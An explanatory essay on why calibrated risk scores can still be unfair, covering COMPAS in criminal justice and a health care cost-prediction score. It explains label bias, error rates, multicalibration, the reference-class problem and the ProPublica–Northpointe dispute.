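# Why Calibration Does Not Guarantee Fairness: Risk Scores in Criminal Justice and Health Care

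## Risk scores and the records they learn from

A risk score is a number that either estimates a person's chance of some future outcome or ranks people by that estimate. Judges in the United States consult risk scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and banks use them to screen loan applicants. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) adds child-abuse cases, building inspections and the allocation of donor kidneys. New uses keep appearing, such as a system to predict violence by prisoners, which Michigan's prison department was due to begin testing on December 1, 2026 (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). A prisoner's classification there affects how freely he can move around and which activities and courses he can join.

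One common test of such a score is calibration. A score is calibrated when, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk go on to have the recorded outcome. Even when this holds for Black people and white people separately, whether the score treats both groups alike depends a good deal on what the recorded outcome is, and so on how people build these scores.

### Two scores

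The best-known risk score in criminal justice is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in 1998 and sells it to pretrial services, probation and parole offices, and prisons. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reported that most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and that the county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain them before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states received scores of this general kind at sentencing. Equivant itself, in its undated *Let's Connect the Dots*, counts more than 100 systems for supervision, inmate classification and risk assessment, with corrections departments in seven states among its customers.

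The health care case concerns a score used to choose patients for "high-risk care management." These programs give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because the programs are expensive, hospitals and insurers ration places, largely by score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

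### From past cases to a decision

A risk score can be a simple formula that isn't learned from data. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters, and a doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using it as a risk score. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses this example and points out that the index tends to overstate the risk of tall people, so even a simple formula can make mistakes that fall on one group.

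Most of the scores that matter here come from data. A developer starts with past cases, where each person's outcome is already on record. Each case needs features, the facts available at the time of scoring (age, earlier arrests, diagnoses), and a label, the recorded outcome (such as a new arrest or the next year's medical bills). The developer then fits a model, a formula that turns the features into a number that matches the labels as closely as possible across all the past cases. The model gives the same number to anyone with the same features.

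In the simplest version the model is a lookup table. Take everyone in the data who is 1.76 meters tall and weighs 68 kilograms, count the share with diabetes, and give that share as a score to the next person of that height and weight. In symbols, the ideal score is

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x),

where X stands for the features, and Y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The right-hand side reads "the share of people with features x who have the outcome." With more than a handful of features the table has more cells than there are people to fill them, so developers fit a formula that fills the gaps. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call r(x) the true risk and treat any actual score as an approximation to it, which may be a loose one.

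The formula can be quite simple. According to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager*, the pretrial version of COMPAS takes ten minutes and has 12 items covering criminal history, substance use, family, work and education, and living situation. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the formula for the scale that predicts violent recidivism (reoffending). The software multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The inputs are current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance. Northpointe based the weights on how strongly each input was associated with later offenses against persons in its own study data. Neither this scale nor the health score uses race as an input.

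An imaginary case in the guide shows how much the weights matter. A man of 51 has five earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offenses. Police first arrested him at 33, and he has no history of noncompliance. His violence score is in the third decile, which counts as low. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the same history of violence would put him in the eighth decile, which counts as high. The formula gives age a lot of weight because it predicted later violence well in the past cases.

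A weighted sum like this has no natural unit, so Northpointe converts it into a rank from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people already in the justice system. Ranks 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than those of about 70 percent of the norm group, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. According to the guide, if the norm group consisted of very violent offenders, a low rank would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. By default, the software also compares women with women and men with men, so a woman's 8 and a man's 8 are ranks within different groups. To find the chance of reoffending for people ranked 8, someone has to track them and count how many reoffend.

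The last step is a threshold, the score above which someone treats a person differently. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care program. For those above the 55th, primary care doctors received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not only on statistics. If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the best threshold is a 50 percent risk; if false alarms are more harmful, it should be higher. In diabetes screening, false alarms are much less harmful than misses. A patient may miss some work for a needless test, but undetected diabetes can damage the kidneys and eyes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite evidence that screening is typically worthwhile at any risk above 1.5 percent.

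### What the score is about and what the record holds

The outcome a decision-maker cares about, called the target, can differ from the label, which is the outcome in the data. So far we have treated them as the same. When nobody has measured the target directly, the label serves as a proxy for it.

In criminal justice, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but databases record arrests, charges and convictions, not crimes themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that arrests and convictions are typically all that anyone observes. Descriptions of risk scores tend to switch between offenses and these records. Northpointe's guide defines the outcome behind its general recidivism scale as a new misdemeanor or felony "offense" within two years, yet most of the accuracy studies in the guide count arrests, and a few count convictions. In a 2009 study, the company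 defined recidivism as an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. For most of its analysis, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Under any of these definitions, a burglar whom the police never catch is recorded as not reoffending, and under the looser ones, an innocent person who is arrested is recorded as reoffending.

In the health care case, the target is the need for care and the label is medical spending. The score uses a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. There are decent reasons for this choice. Health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure, whereas spending is one number that insurers already record carefully, and saving money is part of the purpose of these programs. Predicting spending was also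 normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Sicker people do cost more on average, but a sick person who never gets to a doctor costs very little.

Hospitals want to know which patients would benefit most from the program, but that is a hard question about cause and effect, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The score therefore uses spending as a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit.

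Some data sets include both a proxy and the target, or something close to the target. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national health survey that recorded each person's blood test results and whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. Unlike the blood test, the diagnosis depends on how often a person sees a doctor. Researchers call it label bias when the gap between a proxy label and the target is systematically larger for one group than for another.

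Records can also leave people out. Northpointe built its pretrial scale from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, and according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), these defendants had been assessed and then released. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so there is no outcome to use as a label. The same problem arises once a score is in use. If a judge detains everyone with a high score, nobody finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble. If a nurse's visits keep a patient out of the hospital, the patient's file may look like that of someone who was never at much risk. The standard theory assumes that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome, but *Classification* acknowledges that this assumption often fails.

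### Reading a two-by-two table

A threshold and a label together sort people into four groups. In an invented example with 1,000 people, the score flags 300 as high risk.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four figures come straight out of the table:

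- The base rate is the share of the whole group that had the outcome: 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the score flagged: 120 of 800, or 15 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the score missed: 20 of 200, or 10 percent.
- The share of flagged people who had the outcome is 180 of 300, or 60 percent. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value.

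The 120 people in the top middle box are counted in two of these figures, which are easy to confuse. They are 15 percent of everyone who did not have the outcome and 40 percent of everyone flagged. A defendant who is not going to reoffend would want to know the first figure, because it is the chance that the score will flag someone like him anyway, while a judge with a flagged defendant in front of her would want to know the second.

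Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the agency raises it and no longer flags 100 people, 20 of whom had the outcome and 80 of whom did not. The false positive rate drops from 15 to 5 percent, but the false negative rate rises from 10 to 20 percent. Only a score that perfectly separated people who had the outcome from those who did not would avoid this tradeoff.

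All of these figures count labels. If the label in the left-hand column is "arrested within two years," then a false positive is a flagged person whom the police did not arrest in that time, whether or not the person committed a crime.

### Who pays for a mistake

A high COMPAS score leads to burdens such as a higher bond, a stay in jail before trial or closer supervision, while a high care-management score brings a patient help. A defendant can therefore lose his freedom if his score is too high, whereas the risk for a patient is a score that is too low, which can make her miss out on a nurse's help.

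Errors in a person's score can also harm others. A COMPAS score that is too low may lead a judge to release someone who then hurts another person. In the care program, the automatic threshold is a percentile, so only 3 percent of patients can be above it. If a patient is above it only because their score is too high, they take a place that another patient would have had.

Calibration concerns average outcomes among people who share a score. Northpointe's guide describes risk assessment as a way to identify groups of higher-risk offenders, not any particular high-risk individual, and the company expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases. An agency that handles thousands of people can plan around averages, but a defendant or patient has only one score, based on whatever label the developer had available.

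## What calibration means and what it leaves open

Let R be the risk that a score states for a person, Y the label, coded 1 or 0 as before, and G the person's group. A score is calibrated overall when, for every value r,

E[Y | R = r] = r.

The left-hand side is the average of Y among people with the score r, which is simply the share of them who had the outcome. Calibration within groups requires the same of each group g separately:

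E[Y | R = r, G = g] = r.

A score can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all have a score of 30 percent, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women go on to have the outcome. In total, 60 of the 200 people, or 30 percent, have the outcome, so the score is calibrated overall, but it understates the men's risk and overstates the women's.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use a looser definition that drops the "= r". People with the same score must have the outcome equally often in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. COMPAS has to be judged by this version because its scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities. The looser definition also allows some strange scores. For example, if r(x) is a person's true risk, the score 1 − r(x) meets the definition even though it gives the safest people the highest numbers.

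An even weaker check compares only a group's average score with its overall rate of the outcome. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.00 for Black, white, male and female patients. But overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this ratio. The average gap between predicted and observed risk, ignoring its direction, was 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the other groups. A gap of 1.5 percentage points is small, but the ratio could be 1.00 even if the gap were large.

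Suppose from here on that the label is perfect, so that it always matches the target. Calibration is a weak requirement even then.

### Why people want it

If a score is calibrated within racial groups, a judge can interpret "30 percent" the same way whether the defendant is Black or white. If it is not, she has a reason to raise some defendants' scores and lower others' based on race.

COMPAS scores in Broward County were not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that less than 50 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or above would therefore jail some women while releasing men who were just as risky. Some judges apparently discount women's scores mentally, and some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin,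 use separate tools for women.

### What calibration does not measure

Predictive parity is a property of decisions, so it depends on a threshold. It requires that among people flagged as high risk, the same share in each group has the outcome. A calibrated score does not guarantee this. Say that a court flags everyone above 50 percent, which comes to 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 50 of them have a 60 percent risk and 50 have a 90 percent risk, so 75 will have the outcome. In the second, 90 have a 60 percent risk and 10 have a 90 percent risk, so only 63 will. Every individual score is right, and predictive parity still fails. (Error rates can also differ between groups under a calibrated score, for related reasons.)

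Ranking ability is a separate property, usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. A score that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1, and one that ranks no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, cutting every score in half would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

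Medical researchers have often checked fairness by comparing AUCs across groups. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the winning model from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma from skin images. Its AUC was 0.949 on 10,982 images, with no significant difference between men and women in either age bracket. A separate test still found miscalibration in at least one subgroup. Most of the miscalibration was overstated risk, and age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to it. The researchers could conclude little about skin color because their data included very few patients with darker skin.

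The reverse also happens. A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated and cannot rank anyone.

### Calibrated scores that ignore information

If 50 of 100 loan applicants have a 10 percent risk of default and the other 50 have a 30 percent risk, about 5 of the first group and 15 of the second will default. A lender that cannot tell the groups apart, or does not try, gives all 100 a score of 20 percent. This score is calibrated because about 20 of the 100 default. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 15 percent, it refuses all 100, including the 50 lower-risk applicants it would have accepted had it scored the groups separately. With a threshold of 25 percent, it accepts all 100, including the 50 higher-risk applicants.

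Both versions are calibrated, but they differ on other measures. The average squared gap between score and outcome is 0.15 with separate scores of 10 and 30 percent, and 0.16 with a score of 20 percent for everyone. The AUC is about 0.66 with the separate scores and 0.5 with the single score.

If every member of a group is given the group's average risk as a score, the share who have the outcome will match the score, however badly the group was chosen. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that someone who wanted to discriminate could use this to harm a group or to favor it. If the average minority applicant falls just short of the standard for a loan, scoring all minority applicants at their average denies loans to those who would qualify individually. If the average white defendant is below the threshold for detention, scoring all white defendants at their average releases those whose own risk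 is above it.

Their main example is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods. A bank bases its score on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default about equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. Here is a version with invented numbers, again with a threshold of 15 percent:

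| Neighborhood | Black applicants with 10% risk / 30% risk | White applicants with 10% risk / 30% risk | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 40 / 40 | 10 / 10 | 20% | Refuse |
| West | 18 / 2 | 72 / 8 | 12% | Approve |

The score is calibrated within both races. In East, 20 percent of applicants of each race would default; in West, 12 percent would. Yet the bank rejects 40 of the 58 safe Black applicants (69 percent) and 10 of the 82 safe white ones (12 percent). It also lends to ten people in West with a 30 percent risk of default, eight of them white.

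A bank that does this on purpose loses money on the good customers it refuses, so the profit motive offers some protection. But an inexperienced developer who leaves out important predictors can produce the same result by accident, and a rational developer can produce it too. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that puts its modeling effort into more profitable groups and assigns everyone in a poorer group the same low chance of repaying.

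Every score leaves out some information, so coarseness alone isn't a valid objection. The redlining argument has force because the bank already had the applicants' incomes and credit histories, or could easily have got them. An auditor needs those facts too, because scores and outcomes by race won't reveal the problem.

Reporting scores as "low," "medium" or "high," as Northpointe does with COMPAS, makes calibration an even less reliable guide to fairness. Suppose an agency has accurate scores and divides them into categories at the same cut points for everyone. The "high" members of one group may still be riskier on average than those of another, because a larger share of them score far above the cut point. The categories are then miscalibrated, even though the agency held everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that an agency can also choose different cut points for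 each group so that its categories are calibrated, yet detain people in one group at a level of risk at which it releases people in the other.

### The reference-class problem

Defenders of calibration within groups often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for every group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it is false because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

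Her example is an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. Read the 8 as a stated risk of 80 percent. The actual rates are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80 percent for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 indicates a risk of 80 percent if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5 percent if we consider only her sex, and 70 percent if we consider all three.

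Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it goes back to John Venn in the 19th century. A person's probability seems to depend on which group we put them in, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Hu objects that the Same Meaning picture assumes an answer. If calibration by race settled what everybody's score means, then each person's racial group would have to be the right one, and learning that Emily is a woman or has a disability should not change anyone's estimate of her risk. That is very unlikely. Calibration within *every* group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it, since for any other predictor we can collect the people it got wrong and call them a group. Hu adds that anyone with a method for finding the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly and would not need calibration to interpret a score.

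Some defenders of calibration reply that their claim is only about groups, and that women's scores, taken together, mean the same as men's. Hu thinks this offers little to the individuals being scored, because nobody receives a score "as a woman" and the average woman is not a real person. She still leaves room for other justifications of calibration, such as its use as a diagnostic check.

The strong version of the Same Meaning picture is false. In the table, the score is exactly calibrated by race, yet an 8 can go with any rate from 60 to 100 percent. A more modest version is true by the definition of calibration. If a judge knows *only* a defendant's score and race, knowing the race does not improve her estimate of the risk. But judges can also see a defendant's age and sex, and race can then add information about the risk. Among women with an 8, the rate is 70 percent for Black women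 and 65 percent for white women.

We learn more from a failure of calibration than from a success. When women who score 7 in Broward County reoffend less often than men who score 7, some women's scores must be too high relative to some men's, and taking sex into account, which is already known, would improve the score. We can infer this without knowing any individual woman's true risk. Hu accepts that miscalibration implies that at least two people with the same score have different risks, but she warns against concluding which people they are.

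Requiring calibration in every conceivable group is also too strict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year in advance, gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80 percent chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The two dry days form a group for which the forecast was badly off, but nobody could have picked them out beforehand. A more reasonable requirement is calibration in every group that someone could identify from the data at hand.

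Such groups can be large and still escape notice. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) examined six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from a trial in the early 1990s. All six had AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good overall calibration. An algorithm repeatedly split the patients wherever predictions and outcomes diverged most, so the researchers did not have to name groups in advance. They also estimated each patient's risk under one of the two drugs being compared, so that the effect of the other drug would not look like an overestimate. One of the more elaborate models substantially understated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overstated the risk of 5,993 American patients with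 milder signs. Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, so an audit by race or sex alone could easily have missed them. Neher and Wolfson caution that such a gap does not by itself prove unfairness, which depends on how doctors use the model.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned the idea of identifiable groups into a definition. Choose a collection C of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α, such as 0.01. A score is multicalibrated if, in every group S in C and at every score v,

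| E[p | S, R = v] − v | ≤ α,

where p is a person's true risk given the available information. The definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group, because some combinations of group and score contain too few people to check. The collection can be very large. It might contain every group that someone can describe with four attributes, such as women under 30 who rent and have no earlier defaults. The groups need not involve race or sex at all.

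The repair works as follows:

1. Start with some score for everyone. The original algorithm starts at 50 percent, but an existing score will do.
2. Pick a group and a narrow band of scores, and compare the average score of the people in both with how often they had the outcome.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all their scores by that gap.
4. Go through all the groups and bands again, and stop when no gap is too large.

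In the loan example, suppose the lender records who has a steady job, and the 50 safe applicants are the ones who do. Their score is 20 percent but their default rate is 10 percent, so the algorithm lowers their scores by 10 points. The other 50 applicants with a score of 20 percent have a default rate of 30 percent, so the algorithm raises their scores by 10 points. The lender can now accept the safe applicants.

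When groups overlap, correcting the scores for one group can make them wrong for another, so the algorithm has to keep rechecking the groups. Suppose that, for Hu's table, the collection contains only the two sexes, the two races and the two ages. Everyone starts at 80 percent. The check by sex moves women to 67.5 percent. Among people at 67.5 percent, the rate is now 70 percent for Black people and 65 percent for white people, so the scores are no longer calibrated by race. The next correction moves Emily, who is white, to 65 percent. Among people at 65 percent, the rate is 60 percent for 35-year-olds and 70 percent for 20-year-olds, so the check by age moves Emily to 70 percent, the rate for white women of her age.

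The second repair moved Emily's score away from 70 percent, so a repair can make an individual's score less accurate. But every repair brings the scores closer to the true risks in total. If n people's scores are off by δ on average, shifting them all by δ reduces the sum of their squared errors by nδ². Each repair reduces that sum by at least a fixed minimum, and the sum cannot drop below zero, so the process has to end.

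For the same reason, a developer can make any existing score multicalibrated with at most a small increase in squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove this, and also that if the scores change a lot, they become more accurate. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the developer has to save the corrections as a list and apply them, in order, to each new person's score.

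The main difficulty with multicalibration is the amount of data it needs. The number of past cases required grows slowly with the number of groups but very quickly as the tolerance shrinks. By the bound in the 2017 paper, halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45. Computing time is also a problem, because in the worst case the algorithm has to check the groups one by one. When data is limited, setting some aside for a separate multicalibration step may not be the best use of it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which models with ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models whose developers had set aside data for this step.

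Clinical researchers mostly still check a few groups named in advance. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, found calibration gaps of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, for patients of other or unknown race. It flagged both groups for recalibration before any hospital uses the model. Researchers can also deal with the problem during training. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, a method that accounts for race groups reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.518 to 0.299. The error rose slightly for white and Asian patients and barely changed overall. Neither approach would necessarily help a group like Neher and Wolfson's 5,013 patients.

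Multicalibration addresses redlining if the bank recorded the facts that distinguish safe applicants and has enough past cases like theirs. If the bank recorded only zip codes, every group in C is a set of zip codes, and the score in the East and West example is already multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Hu's objection also still applies, because some groups will always be missing from C, but it is weaker, since the choice of groups matters less when there are thousands of them than when there are two.

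A larger collection does not correct a bad label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not address "unfair" data. At each step, the algorithm compares scores with recorded outcomes and moves the scores closer to them. If the label is a new arrest, and police arrest people in one neighborhood more readily for the same conduct, the algorithm will raise the scores there until they match the arrests. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes an attempt to measure and repair multicalibration with weak labels, which are imperfect stand-ins for the true outcome. In its first experiment, which used artificial data, the researchers knew exactly how the weak labels related to the true ones, but a court that has only arrest records does not know how arrests relate to crimes.

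## ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and the maker's reply

The best-known dispute about the fairness of a risk score is based entirely on arrest records. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, denied this, as did three criminal justice researchers who reanalyzed the data. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure bias.

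### How ProPublica built its data

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large and uses COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in just under 4 percent.

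ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The clerk's records did not include arrests outside the county. ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a flag. It based this on Northpointe's guide, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

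ProPublica's analyses used different numbers of people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) traces how the numbers fell. The last 756 people on the list are missing for no clear reason, and ProPublica excluded another 670 because it could not find a criminal case for them, leaving 10,331. To compare error rates, ProPublica tried to remove people with less than two years of follow-up, though it did not fully succeed, as discussed below. This left 7,214. Its regression also needed details of the case that had led to the COMPAS assessment, such as whether the charge was a felony. ProPublica looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment and excluded people for whom it found none, which left 6,172.

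### The error rates

These are the counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants among the 7,214:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants the rate was 23 percent. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest to whom COMPAS had given low scores, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

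ProPublica also tried flagging only defendants with scores of 8 and above. Fewer people were flagged by mistake, but the false positive rate for Black defendants was now three times the rate for white defendants. The separate scale for violent crime had false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. It was also a poor predictor, since only 20 percent of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

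The same table contains the main evidence for the maker's defense of the score. Among flagged defendants, 63 percent of Black people and 59 percent of white people were arrested again. ProPublica published these figures too and said the score was correct at roughly the same rate for both races.

### "45 percent more likely"

Black defendants in Broward County had longer records on average and more new arrests, so a gap in scores could reflect only those differences. To test this, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the odds of a medium or high score. It included race, sex, age group, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person was later arrested again. Angwin and colleagues reported that, with the other factors taken into account, COMPAS was 45 percent more likely to predict a new crime for a Black defendant than for a white one.

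The regression table shows where the 45 percent comes from. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no new arrest, the log of the odds of a medium or high score is −1.526, which is an 18 percent chance. Being Black adds 0.477 to the log of the odds and raises the chance to 26 percent, about 1.45 times as high. The ratio is different for other defendants. Each prior adds 0.269, so if both men had ten priors, the chances would be 76 percent for the white man and 84 percent for the Black man, who would be only 10 percent more likely to be flagged. The "77 percent" that Angwin and colleagues reported for violent crime is also a ratio for one kind of defendant.

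A more serious problem is that the regression leaves out some of COMPAS's inputs, including answers about jobs, schooling and drug use. COMPAS does not use race, and it applies one formula to everyone in the county, so the coefficient on race would have been zero if ProPublica had included every input in the right form. The coefficient was 0.477, which means that some inputs were missing or only roughly measured, and that these differ between Black and white defendants. The regression can't show that COMPAS treats Black people worse than white people who gave the same answers, though it is fair to ask whether a court should count such answers against a defendant.

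### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The full reply is a paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), and its title names the two properties the company claimed for COMPAS, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity."

Accuracy equity means the score is about as accurate for one group as for the other. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race. Barenstein later calculated from ProPublica's data that the flag, or its absence, matched the outcome for 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants.

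To test predictive parity, Northpointe grouped defendants by score instead of by outcome. In ProPublica's table, 37 percent of the Black defendants COMPAS flagged had no new arrest, compared with 41 percent of the white defendants it flagged. Among defendants with low scores, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. By these measures, if COMPAS was too harsh on either group, it was slightly too harsh on white defendants.

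Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the analysis accounted for this difference statistically. That is true of the regression, which includes later arrests, but the false positive rates that made the headlines are not adjusted.

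ProPublica quoted one commentator who thought the score might be unbiased from the judge's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. For a judge, a flag meant nearly the same chance of reoffending for both races, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Both findings come from the same four rows of counts, and arithmetic makes it very hard for a score to do well on both measures when base rates differ. ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) lists two replies to the company, in which the newsroom stood by its conclusions after re-examining the data.

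### The case made by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published the most detailed defense, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. One was a university researcher, one worked at a justice policy institute and one worked at the administrative office of the federal courts. They endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that ProPublica's article, which they considered badly argued, would push officials back toward unaided judgment, which decades of research have found to be less accurate, just as both political parties were becoming interested in reducing imprisonment.

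Their own test was close to a test of calibration. They took the 5,278 Black and white defendants from the regression sample and counted new arrests in each band:

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

The overall gap of 13 points shrinks to 2 or 3 points in the upper bands. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, so COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. The researchers then ran a regression in the usual direction, predicting a new arrest from age, sex, race and the 1-to-10 score. Without the score, being Black multiplied the odds of an arrest by 1.45. With the score included, that fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. A one-point rise in the score also went with the same increase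 in the odds for both races. The researchers concluded that a given score translates into "roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" whatever the defendant's race.

COMPAS scores were only roughly calibrated by race. The 6-point gap in rearrest rates in the low band is too large to be chance, given that the band held about 1,400 people of each race. Some of the gap probably arises because the band covers several scores, and white defendants' scores were bunched at the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. Calibration was worse for violent crime, where 47 percent of high-scoring Black defendants and 38 percent of high-scoring white defendants had a new arrest for violence. Both gaps run against ProPublica's thesis, because Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants in the same band.

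Flores and colleagues made several criticisms of ProPublica's methods, and these vary in strength.

They objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales for such defendants, so the objection is at least as much a criticism of the county as of ProPublica.

They also objected to the two-way split and thought ProPublica should have repeated its analysis with "medium" grouped with "low." When they did this, the false positive rates dropped to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 62 and 80 percent, respectively. They took these changes as a reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusions. However, the false positive rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times, much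 as ProPublica had found with its own stricter cutoff.

ProPublica's critics had a stronger case against a third analysis, which tracked how soon people were arrested again. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, and for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score worked differently for the two races. But the p-value for the difference was about 0.057, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, even though trivial differences can be significant in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

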